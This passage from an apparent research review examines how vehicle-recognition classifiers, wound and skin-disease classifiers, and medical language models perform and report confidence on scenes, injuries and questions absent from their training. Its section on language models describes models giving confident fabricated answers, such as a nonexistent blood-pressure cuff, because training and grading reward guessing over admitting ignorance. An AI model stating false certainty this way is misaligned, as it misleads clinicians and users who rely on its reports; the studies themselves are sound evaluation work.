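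The paper calls these errors "a confident identification of a different, known vehicle", but it reports no confidence scores. The network never answered "unknown" because a closed-set classifier cannot give that answer. The experiment showed which vehicles the network named by mistake, but the network could have named them with very low confidence. If it had learned only that a steep view means one of thirty vehicles, it might have given each a probability of about 3 percent and still named one of the thirty almost every time.

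The radar tests also don't measure the mistake in SEI's desert-to-snow scenario, where a civilian vehicle is labeled as military. MSTAR contains military vehicles, and ATRNet-STAR contains civilian ones. Liu and colleagues combined them in one test with 50 vehicle types, but they reported overall accuracy, not how often a civilian vehicle received a military label. Even a low count would have been weak evidence that the network recognized the vehicles, because the two sets were collected with different radars over different ground, and a network could separate military from civilian using those differences alone.

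### Cameras over snow

Snow itself has received more attention in work on camera images. For *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues (2023) flew a drone over northern Sweden at heights of 120 to 250 meters and recorded 22 videos, mostly in snowy conditions. They marked 26,313 cars in 8,450 frames. The task is detection, which means finding each car in a wide view, not naming its type.

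Mokayed and colleagues trained two common detectors on part of this footage and tested them on the rest. YOLOv5s found 34 percent of the cars, and 54 percent of the objects it marked were cars. YOLOv8s found 22 percent, and 66 percent of its marks were correct. Varying the training images, for instance by rotating them and shifting their colors, raised the share of cars found to 48 percent for YOLOv5s and 35 percent for YOLOv8s. For comparison, they list results for YOLOv5s on two other drone datasets, where it found more than 90 percent of the vehicles.

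The detectors had already trained on snow, so this was not a move from desert to snow. The results show that the conditions are difficult even with suitable training data. It is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from snow, since the cars are also very small from 250 meters and the winter light is poor. The choice of detector also matters a lot. In *Vehicle Detection Performance in Nordic Region* (Mokayed, Saini and colleagues, 2024), DETR, a transformer-based detector, found 62.5 percent of the cars, and a refined version found 70.2 percent.

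A detector that misses a car fails differently from a classifier that misnames one. Detectors normally discard any object they score below a confidence threshold, so the operator sees an empty patch on the screen and has nothing to question.

### Battlefield footage and simulated weather

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research institute, tested models on military vehicles in real combat footage. They cut 289 pictures of vehicles out of three public videos from Ukraine and labeled them by function, such as truck, armored personnel carrier or self-propelled artillery. They then classified the pictures with a version of CLIP, a *vision-language model* trained on images paired with text. CLIP scores how well a picture matches each written description in a list and picks the best match. It can therefore classify vehicles without any labeled training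 pictures of them, which is known as *zero-shot* classification.

Accuracy was 81 percent on the first video, which was the snowy one, 45 percent on the second and 88 percent on the third, so snow was not the main obstacle. Alblas and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on the second video to its poor image quality. When they used software to group similar pictures, the model identified every vehicle correctly in two of the groups from the snowy video, although these held only 26 and 15 pictures.

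The evidence is thin. Frames from one video tend to show the same few vehicles, so the 289 pictures amount to far fewer independent tests, and one vehicle that is hard to recognize could account for much of the 45 percent. The TNO team notes that CLIP's developers may also have included these public videos in its training data.

An earlier TNO study controlled the conditions more closely. For *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 vehicle types, including the T-72, the Leopard 2 and the BTR-80. They covered increasing amounts of each picture with gray, from none of it to all of it. Some patterns used small dots or streaks to imitate snow or rain, and others used solid bars or a block that slid across the picture.

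Scattered cover reduced accuracy much more than solid cover. With about 80 percent of the picture hidden, one large model lost 60 points of accuracy under rain but only 22 under bars. A solid bar leaves the visible parts of the vehicle intact, while streaks break up every part of it. Maps of the areas that most influenced one model showed those areas spreading from the vehicle to the background once rain covered 20 percent of the image. The dots and streaks resemble falling snow, but not snow lying on a vehicle or whitening the ground around it.

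The same study tested the effect of adapting a general model to military vehicles. One CLIP model got 55.6 percent of clear pictures right without adaptation. Training only its final layer on 16 pictures per vehicle type raised this to 84.0 percent, and retraining the whole model raised it to 93.3 percent. With simulated snow over 30 percent of the picture, however, the model with the retrained final layer scored 43.1 percent, below the original's 49.1 percent, even though it had done better on clear pictures.

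Van Woerden and colleagues conclude that adaptation trades robustness for accuracy, but this depends on their measure. They divide a model's average accuracy over all levels of cover by its accuracy on clear pictures, which lowers the score of a model that does well on clear pictures. Under snow, the original model scores 54 percent, the model with a retrained final layer 36 percent and the fully retrained model 44.5 percent. Multiplying each score by the model's clear-picture accuracy gives its average accuracy under snow, which is about 30, 30 and 42 percent respectively. By this measure, full retraining was well worth doing, and the fully retrained model matched or beat the original at every level of snow.

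### Vehicles for which a system has no training pictures

The tests so far changed the surroundings, the view or the picture quality. A vehicle type absent from training is a semantic shift, which larger vision-language models may be able to handle because they can name things in free text. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) combined such models with YOLO-World, a detector that searches an image for whatever a written keyword describes. The researchers gave the detector only the word "vehicle", cut out each object it found, and asked a vision-language model to name it.

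One of the paper's datasets contains 2,595 images of eight vehicle classes at distances of 1 to 5 kilometers. GPT-4o was among the strongest of the 13 models. When it had to describe a vehicle's features before choosing from a list, it was right in 73.6 percent of cases at 1 kilometer and 73.5 percent at 2 kilometers, but only 36.4 percent at 3 to 5 kilometers. The original CLIP was right in 18.4, 14.2 and 1.4 percent of cases at the same distances. The list included the option "novel", which the models could choose when nothing else fitted. The paper does not report how often they chose it.

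On 200 computer-generated desert scenes, GPT-4o named 64.2 percent of vehicles correctly without a list to choose from, and 61.2 percent after the researchers added simulated rain. Scores without a list may be too high because the researchers counted the keyword a model gave most often for each class as its name for that class, so a model that regularly used the wrong word for a vehicle could have received credit. GPT-4o and its main rivals in this test date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

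In one image badly degraded by rain, GPT-4o labeled a tank a boat. Its explanation cited a curved hull and the water around it. LLaVA-Next, a much smaller model, did not identify the object as a vehicle. That answer was less specific, but it would probably have been more useful to an analyst than a wrong label with a well-argued explanation.

The detector, by contrast, reported low confidence. When Ranasinghe and colleagues prompted YOLO-World with the names of specific vehicles, it often drew a correct box around an unfamiliar one but gave it a confidence score below 0.1, such as 0.02 or 0.005. This is direct evidence that not every system is confident on unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary confidence threshold would have removed these vehicles from the output, which is partly why the researchers used the general keyword.

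Apart from that observation, these radar and camera studies measure accuracy, not confidence. None of them reports calibration, so they can't show whether a vehicle classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy in a new scene. The closest measurements come from Lehmann and colleagues, whose networks stayed overconfident under artificial cloud, but these cover overhead images in general. Filling the gap would take little extra work, because a classifier like Shaya's already computes a probability for every answer and a researcher would only need to save it.

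### Does broader pretraining solve the problem?

One could argue that these failures come from small datasets, and that a model trained on enough pictures will have seen snow, rain and most of the world's armored vehicles. The camera results support this argument. The largest model in the TNO occlusion tests, with 1.9 billion parameters, correctly identified the vehicle in 88.5 percent of clear pictures without any training on the 18-type dataset. It also kept more of its accuracy under simulated snow than a 90-million-parameter model of the same family, scoring 71 percent against 47 percent on TNO's measure.

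The radar results are much less encouraging. SARATR-X is a radar model trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 SAR images. Liu and colleagues compared it with HiViT, which has the same design but not the radar pretraining.

| Change between training and test | HiViT | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| None (random division) | 86.8% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 70.7% | 89.2% |
| Polarization (orientation of the radar waves) | 67.1% | 84.6% |
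| Depression angle, from 15 degrees to steeper | 31.4% | 39.9% |
| Scene | 15.8% | 19.5% |

Radar pretraining added about 18 points when the sensor settings changed but fewer than 4 when the scene changed, so it helps little with the kind of shift in SEI's scenario.

Shaya found a possible reason. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR and 67.5 percent on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points more than ConvNeXt, which had trained on everyday photographs. The two scored about the same on whole images. The radar model had apparently become better at using the background, perhaps because filling in hidden parts of radar images mostly teaches a network about terrain. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 percent on whole images and 26.1 percent with the surroundings blanked out. It did worse than ConvNeXt there, but Liu and colleagues found that it did better, so the result seems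 to depend on how each team trained the models. Both teams tested only one radar foundation model, and one pretrained differently might do better.

Pictures from the new area seem to help more reliably. In *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used unlabeled footage from the Nordic dataset to train an additional part of a small detector. The detector's score rose from 61.3 to 70.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cars and false alarms. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) converted color photographs from a new dataset into artificial infrared images and trained a detector on them. Its score rose from 50.8 to 60.1 on a dataset similar to the original training data and from 25.6 to 38.4 on a less similar one, though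 real infrared images from those datasets would have helped more.

Both methods require someone to have photographed the new area first. That is feasible before a planned deployment but not when a unit moves at short notice, and neither method helps with a vehicle that an opponent has kept hidden. The optimist is probably right about cameras and well-photographed vehicles at fairly close range. For radar in new scenes, the available results are evidence against that view, and any model will have few public pictures of a newly fielded vehicle to learn from.

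## Tests of medical image classifiers on wounds and conditions absent from training

Medical researchers have trained a classifier on some conditions, shown it pictures of others, and checked whether its confidence fell, which the vehicle studies mostly did not do. The most informative test concerns skin disease, because clinics have many photographs of rashes and very few of blast wounds.

### How a wound classifier works

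*WILLIE* (Maddikunta, Hamlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent wound classifier. One version combines two large networks that other developers had already trained on general image collections. These networks turn a photograph into a long list of numbers, called features, that capture its shapes, colors and textures. The researchers left both networks unchanged and trained only the remaining 4 percent of the system on wound photographs. The system ends in a closed-set classifier with five classes.

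The system labels each photograph as a diabetic, pressure, surgical or venous wound, or as "no wound". (Venous wounds come from poor circulation in the veins, usually in the leg.) It classified 215 of 234 test photographs correctly (91.9 percent). But if a medic gave it a picture of a fragment wound, it would have to return one of these five labels. The label closest to a refusal is "no wound", which means that there is nothing to treat.

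The test photographs came from the same wound center in Milwaukee as nearly two thirds of the training photographs. *Multiclass Wound Image Classification using an Ensemble Deep CNN-based Classifier* (2020) describes 400 pictures that staff at the center took with an iPad and one model of Canon camera. The 91.9 percent result is therefore weak evidence of performance at other clinics and no evidence of performance on other kinds of wound.

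Other classifiers use different lists of classes with similar gaps. *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (2026) uses a public image collection with ten classes, including burns, cuts and lacerations but not gunshot or blast wounds. Half of the images were mirrored copies of others, which the researchers removed. A developer who left them in could easily train and test a system on the same wound.

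The burn classifier in *Automated Classification of Second- and Third-Degree Burn Images Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Montecinos-Rodríguez, Torres-Santana and colleagues, 2026) can give only two answers. It outputs only the probability of a third-degree burn and treats everything else as second-degree. The researchers started with 467 photographs from a private clinic in Mexico and dropped the first-degree class because only two photographs showed such burns. They also discarded more than half of the photographs, for reasons that included blur, poor light and bandages over the burn, all of which a medic should expect on a battlefield.

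### A test on 65 unseen skin conditions

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a direct test of how a classifier handles a new kind of injury. The Google team had 14,427 cases, each with up to six photographs, from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases as familiar. The other 199 conditions were each rare but together made up about a fifth of all cases.

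The team divided the rare conditions into three non-overlapping groups, with 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test. The test set contained 1,192 cases of familiar conditions and 937 cases of conditions absent from training.

The simplest detector in the study flags a case when the classifier's highest probability is low. Its AUROC was 0.721. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen unseen case as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier therefore tended to be less confident on unseen conditions, but in about 28 percent of such pairs it was more confident on the unseen case.

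Guha Roy and colleagues then used the 68 rare training conditions to improve detection. They gave each condition its own class, rather than grouping them all into one "other" class, and added up the 68 probabilities to get an unfamiliarity score. For example, a new condition might receive a probability of only 7 percent for each of eight rare diseases, which would add up to a score of 56 percent.

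To train the network, they minimized

L = L_fine + 0.1 × L_coarse

Each term is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability. The first term concerns the exact condition, and the second concerns only whether the condition is common or rare. The second term trains the network to recognize what rare conditions have in common, which is useful when an image shows a condition absent from training. The small weight was important because giving both terms equal weight cut accuracy on familiar conditions to about 50 percent.

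| Method | AUROC | Familiar cases flagged in order to catch 95% of unseen ones | Accuracy on familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low top probability | 0.721 | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| One "other" class | 0.756 | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| A class for each rare condition, with both terms | 0.794 | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| Five such networks combined | 0.830 | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Even the best of these would flag more than half of the familiar cases at that setting. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have conditions absent from the system's training. The combined system would flag 190 of those 200, but also about 490 of the other 800. It would answer for only about 320 patients, including 10 with conditions absent from its training.

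### What a wrong answer costs

To estimate the clinical impact of mistakes, the team also assigned a penalty of 1 to any wrong diagnosis, 0.5 to declining a familiar case, and 0 to a correct diagnosis or to declining an unseen case. The combined system had its lowest total penalty when it caught 92 percent of unseen cases, and its total was lower than an older system's at every detection rate.

Let u be the probability that a case is unseen, and suppose the system misdiagnoses 24 percent of familiar cases, as the combined one did. Under these penalties, answering has an average penalty of u + 0.24(1 − u), while declining has an average penalty of 0.5(1 − u). Declining has the lower penalty once u exceeds about 0.21, so the system should decline to answer even in some cases where the condition is probably familiar.

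Guha Roy and colleagues call their penalties rough approximations, although a dermatologist checked them. The penalties would be very different for a bleeding casualty. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 5 instead of 1, declining would be better even when the condition was certainly familiar, because the expected penalty for answering, 5 × 0.24, is more than the 0.5 for declining. The system would then be worth using only on cases it could diagnose much more reliably. But declining may also do more harm under fire, where a medic may have nobody to ask, than at a skin clinic, where a dermatologist can take over.

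### The limits of holding conditions out

Dermatologists had already diagnosed and named all 65 test conditions that were new to the classifier, and the photographs came from the same sites and types of camera as the other photographs. A wound from a new weapon might differ more from the training data, which could make it easier to detect, or it might closely resemble a familiar wound but need different treatment. Researchers can only hold out injuries they already have pictures of, so no test of this design can measure performance on an injury that nobody has thought of.

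The detection scores are also averages, so a system could score an AUROC of 0.83 over 65 conditions and still detect a few of them very poorly. Encouragingly, the combined system scored 0.892 on conditions that could kill or permanently impair an untreated patient, but this result rests on only 64 cases.

The test was harder than real use in one respect, because a clinic would also see some of the rare conditions in the training set, as Guha Roy and colleagues point out. Those training examples mattered a lot. With 17 rare conditions in training instead of 68, the AUROC of a single network was 0.731, barely better than with none. A developer of a wound classifier would probably need to train on a similar variety of unusual injuries, but the public wound collections described above contain very few.

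Some later researchers have not tested on unseen conditions even when they had the data to do so. The test set of ISIC 2019, a widely used skin-lesion competition, contains 8,238 images, of which 2,047 belong to an "unknown" class absent from training, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. The unknown images were meant to test how a system handles conditions it has no class for. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* removed them because its system had no class for them, and reports results on the other 6,191.

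### A change in the mix of conditions

A classifier can also lose accuracy at a new clinic even when it can name every condition it sees there. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a successor to the Google classifier on patients from 22 clinics around San Francisco. The new system could name 419 conditions. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the reference diagnosis was among the system's first three suggestions. Accuracy was 82.6 percent on cases from the original sources, 73.6 percent on clinicians' photographs from the new clinics and 70.7 percent on patients' own photographs.

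The mix of conditions explained at least a large part of the errors. Skin infections, for example, were more common at the new clinics than in the training data. When the researchers selected cases to match the original mix, accuracy rose to 83.6 percent on clinicians' photographs and 79.1 percent on patients' photographs. Who took the photograph did not explain the errors, nor did the patient's age, sex or skin type.

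Conditions that were rare in the study's training data made up a larger share of the low-confidence cases, so the system's confidence was somewhat lower on them. This comparison does not show how confident its wrong answers were. The researchers also excluded conditions that the system did not support, so the study provides little evidence about truly new ones.

Rikhye and colleagues tried several remedies. Adjusting the scores to the new mix of conditions, without retraining, raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on clinicians' photographs and 8 on patients' photographs. Unlike the single temperature described earlier, this adjustment treats categories of condition separately, so it can change their ranking. Retraining with a random fifth of the new cases raised accuracy on clinicians' photographs only from 72.6 to 74.2 percent, but accuracy rose to 83.7 percent when they chose the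 added cases to favor conditions that were scarce in the original data.

### New conditions, skin tones and hospitals

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effect of new conditions from that of skin tone. They took a network trained on about 35,000 images of growths such as moles and skin cancers, kept its features fixed, and trained a simple classifier on them for each new task. Average accuracy per category was 62 percent on the original kinds of growth and 21 percent on a collection made up mostly of other conditions, such as eczema and infections, where guessing among the seven categories would give 14 percent.

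The classifier had labeled examples of the new conditions in this test, so a missing label cannot explain the result. The network's features barely distinguished the conditions. Training on cancer had apparently discarded details that don't help tell a melanoma from a mole but are essential for telling eczema from ringworm.

The skin-tone effect was smaller. With the type of disease held roughly constant, accuracy differed by 14 points between the best and worst skin-tone groups, and it was lowest for the lightest skin. Each group had fewer than 80 test images, so the true gap could be anywhere from 3 to 28 points. The comparison between the two image collections probably overstates the effect of new conditions, because some of the loss in accuracy may come from the change of camera. The cancer images came from a dermatoscope, a magnifying device held against the skin, while the other collection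 consists of ordinary photographs.

A classifier can become much less accurate at a new hospital, even on diseases it was trained to recognize. *NeuroPlast* reports that a skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna fell from 81.7 to 65.2 percent accuracy on images from Barcelona, and the share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2 to 18.6 percent. In another test, a chest X-ray model trained on children in Guangzhou still caught 99.4 percent of pneumonia cases in a collection from Qatar and Bangladesh, but it wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in about 40 percent of the healthy patients. It still ranked sick patients above healthy ones well (AUROC 0.949), so a higher threshold might correct many of these errors, but no threshold would let the model identify a disease outside its set of labels.

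Some systems transfer well. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* describes a model trained on 6,000 images from two emergency centers. It correctly classified 96 of 100 images from a third center, but all showed hives, shingles or cellulitis, the three conditions it was trained on. *WoundAmbit* (2025) tested networks that outline a wound without classifying it. On body regions absent from training, such as the head and breast, the three best networks lost less than half a point on a 100-point measure of overlap. Outlining an unfamiliar wound is evidently much easier than identifying its type, and a system could outline wounds reliably but misidentify them.

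### Burns and pressure ulcers

Treatment depends on burn depth because deep burns often need skin grafts. Fedor, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Burn Depth Assessment*, reviewed 49 studies and found that newer networks averaged 91.9 percent accuracy. Only a third of the studies separated shallow from deep partial-thickness burns, the distinction that matters most for grafting, and accuracy on that task was about 77 to 80 percent. They warn that the high figures "can be deceiving" because many come from biased datasets and simplified tasks. Expert surgeons also misjudge up to 40 percent of burns, so the labels used for training may be wrong.

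*Artificial Intelligence in Burn and Wound Care* concludes that burn classifiers often do worse with new cameras, lighting or patients. Many developers never check for this. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Burn Assessment* found that many studies tested only on their own data.

In the Mexican burn study, three networks pretrained on everyday photographs scored 93 to 96 percent on the original validation images, but only 69 to 75 percent on 48 images from patients treated at the same clinic about three years later. One of these networks labeled nearly half of the third-degree burns as second-degree. A small network trained from scratch on only the green channel of each image still scored 94 percent. The clinic supplied no patient identifiers, so pictures of one patient could have been in both the training and validation sets, which would have inflated the earlier scores. The study did not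 report whether the networks' predicted probabilities fell along with their accuracy.

Wounds also change as they heal. *Improving Clinical Generalization of Pressure Ulcer Stage Classification Through Saliency-Guided Data Augmentation* reports that nurses used a staging app for three months and put its accuracy at about 80 percent. The app often failed to detect ulcers that were healing from one stage to the next. A nurse would probably notice a missed ulcer, but a wrong stage is harder to spot. *Clinical Validation of Object Detection Models for AI-Based Pressure Injury Stage Classification* reports 87 percent accuracy on 46 clinical cases for a system whose training data excluded deep tissue injuries and ulcers that clinicians could not stage.

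### The supply of combat-wound images

Almost none of this evidence concerns battlefield injuries. The most relevant public dataset, from *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (Kim, Chng and colleagues, 2026), has 1,860 questions about frames from 190 public videos. The labels name the responder's action, such as applying a tourniquet or packing a wound, rather than the type of injury, so a researcher could not use them to test a classifier on a kind of wound left out of its training.

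AI models assigned the labels. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 88, and each judged 69 percent of the labels correct. Kim and colleagues also warn that instructional and training footage differs from real combat casualties.

The dataset tests whether a model declines to answer when a picture lacks the necessary information, for example when the question is how much blood a casualty has lost. Among five openly available models, Qwen2-VL-7B was the best at recognizing treatments, with 85 percent correct, but it declined the smallest share of unanswerable questions, 26 percent. InternVL3-38B recognized 74 percent of treatments and declined 93 percent of the unanswerable questions.

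Studies of weapon injuries are small or use substitutes for patients. *Deep learning in forensic gunshot wound interpretation* classified the distance of the shot using 204 images from a shooting experiment, 41 of them for testing. In *An image classification deep-learning algorithm for shrapnel detection from ultrasound images*, Snider, Hernandez-Torres and Boice (2022) of the US Army Institute of Surgical Research placed eight types of shrapnel in artificial tissue and in pig thighs. Their network, which detected shrapnel but did not recommend treatment, was more than 90 percent accurate on each type in the artificial tissue.

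Surgeons in Ukraine have published individual cases, such as *Retrieval of ferromagnetic fragments from the lung using video-assisted thoracoscopic surgery*, but there appears to be no public collection of labeled wound photographs from the war. Photographs would also miss much of the damage in cases like this, where the fragments were inside the chest.

Images from one war may not represent the wounds seen in the next. According to an abstract from a Ukrainian military hospital in *EPMA-World Congress 2015*, the share of mine and blast wounds in past wars ranged from 13 to 76 percent. At the San Francisco clinics, a much smaller change in the mix of conditions accounted for most of a 9 to 12 point loss in accuracy. Military hospitals may privately hold far larger image collections, which a developer could use to repeat the Google test on real combat injuries by leaving one type of wound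 out of training at a time.

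## Tests of language models that recommend treatment

A wound classifier has to return one of its labels, but a language model writes its answer as text, so it can name a treatment that no developer listed, ask for more information or reply "I don't know". Its confident mistakes therefore can't be due to the lack of a "none of these" option, and researchers mostly look for the cause in how developers train and grade these models.

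### Reading a language model's confidence

A language model produces text in pieces called *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If it has to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, the probability of the token "B" measures its confidence in answer B. Users can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or judge it from the tone of the reply. Researchers sometimes ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer.

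A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can disagree widely. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions after replacing each right answer with an option to abstain. Mistral-7B, a small open model, had an average stated confidence of nearly 100 percent, while its token probabilities averaged 66 percent. For GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the figures were 86 and 88 percent. All four figures were far too high, since abstaining was always the right answer and Mistral-7B chose it on only 24 percent of the questions and GPT-4o on 38 percent. The researchers could not get token probabilities for GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, so they had only its stated confidence.

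### Why a guess can score better than "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model will generate errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate on a simpler task, classifying statements as valid or invalid. They treat the model as classifying a statement as valid when it gives the statement a probability above a set threshold. If the training text contains no pattern that separates true statements from false ones, the model will classify them badly and so must also generate many falsehoods. In their example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

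An injury that appears in a single case report is only partly like a birthday that appears once. Birthdays are arbitrary, but the effects of an injury follow from anatomy and physiology, which medical texts explain repeatedly. The proof probably applies better to errors about the dose of a rarely used drug than to errors about whether a wound will bleed.

In *post-training*, developers refine the model, often to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8 points, and guessing would raise the expected score only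 if the chance of being right were above 75 percent. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalizing admissions of uncertainty, since a few specialized tests would not outweigh the main ones.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so a model can earn a higher reward for a plausible invention than for admitting ignorance. Models may still have a usable signal of doubt. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If they do have such a signal, different incentives could lead them to express more of that doubt.

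### Exam questions whose right answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how models answer familiar questions when the familiar answer is missing. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced each right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. In one question the original answer was "Reassurance", so a model had to work out that every remaining option was wrong.

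Accuracy fell from 92.6 to 83.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 95.6 to 79.4 percent for o3-mini, both reasoning models from early 2025. It fell from 80.9 to 42.6 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024. The patients and their symptoms had not changed, so Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on familiar patterns of question and answer. The models may also have learned a different shortcut, that "none of the other answers" is seldom right in exams. The study did not measure confidence, and no physicians took the altered test, so we don't know how far their scores would have dropped.

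Tahermazandarani and colleagues did measure confidence. Their replacement option read "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original questions | 78.4% | 82.8% |
| Abstained when the right answer was missing | 38.2% | 19.2% |
| Average stated confidence when it was missing | 86.3% | 69.1% |
| Wrong, with a stated confidence above 80%, when it was missing | 42.8% | 18.6% |

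GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many high-confidence errors. GPT-4o expressed high confidence in about 69 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 23 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 more often chose an answer and gave it a lower confidence score. That score is useful to a medic only if the software displays it with the recommended treatment.

The wording of the "insufficient information" option probably makes the models look worse at abstaining than they are. Each question still contained all the information needed to work out the correct answer, which was missing only from the list of options. A careful test-taker could therefore reject "insufficient information" as untrue and choose the nearest remaining option, though not with 90 percent confidence.

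In another part of the study, the researchers left the right answers in place and added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-5's average confidence fell only from 80.9 percent with no warning to 79.8 percent with the strongest one. The researchers treat this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the warnings removed nothing from the questions and GPT-5's accuracy stayed at 82 to 84 percent, so its steady confidence was arguably correct.

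### Unanswerable questions and an invented organ

The MetaMedQA test includes questions with no correct option and questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) note in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* that earlier models struggled with both kinds. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (May 2026) reports results for two OpenAI models on 1,373 MetaMedQA questions.

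| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Missing answers it recognized | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions it recognized | 25.9% | 56.2% |
| AUROC of confidence, right against wrong answers | 0.582 | 0.819 |

GPT-5.5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 6 points, compared with 23 points for GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4.1-nano is a small model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of a newer generation. GPT-5.5 still failed to recognize about a third of the missing answers and 44 percent of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was high.

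Griot and colleagues invented a subject that no model could have studied. A physician described a fictional organ, the Glianorex, with its own hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded the description into textbooks and wrote 488 four-option exam questions in English. Models mostly from 2023 and 2024 averaged 64 percent without having been given the textbooks. Two physicians each scored 27 percent on a sample of 100 questions, about what guessing would give.

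Griot and colleagues found that models often relied on superficial clues and exam technique to pick the right option. Language models wrote the questions, which may have left clues that other language models can easily use. The test had no "I don't know" option, so it can't measure abstention. But the finding weakens the case for judging a medical model by its exam score, because a model can answer correctly about an unfamiliar condition without having any information about it. A model advising on a real casualty would not have four options to compare.

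### A familiar emergency with one decisive difference

In a well-known riddle, a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann describes a reasoning model that was given an altered version stating that the surgeon was the boy's father. The model still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

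Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 medical questions on the same principle. One concerns a patient who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting. Medical texts often mention such drugs together with bleeding in the brain, which makes a brain bleed the familiar answer. But this patient has no brain. The correct reasoning goes as follows:

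1. Lethargy in a patient on an anticoagulant would normally raise the suspicion of a brain bleed, which may need urgent treatment.
2. A patient without a brain cannot have one.
3. An abnormal recording of brain waves is what anyone should expect here, so it does not point to a bleed either.
4. The lethargy may have been present for years. The right step is to ask about the patient's history before considering treatment.

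When asked about such a patient, GPT-4o interpreted the abnormal recording as a sign of possible bleeding. It followed the usual pattern even though the question included the decisive fact.

Another question, closer to combat medicine, is about measuring blood pressure when a limb has been amputated. Staff who doubt a reading normally take it again. OpenAI's o1 recommended repeating the reading on the patient's forehead with a specialized cuff, but no such cuff exists.

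The best model, DeepSeek-R1, answered 52 percent of the 100 questions correctly and o1 answered 48 percent, while five physicians averaged 66 percent. The researchers asked each model every question 15 times, and the leading models repeated their answers much more consistently than their accuracy justified. All the models date from early 2025 or before. The questions were designed to defeat language models, so the scores don't measure how often such cases arise in practice.

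The physicians and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, failed on partly different questions. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those 20 and consistently wrong on eight.

### Whether overconfidence has shrunk

Models from 2024 often reported high confidence in dangerous mistakes. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested how well models explain radiology reports. GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10 on 94 percent of its safety-critical errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 62 percent of its own.

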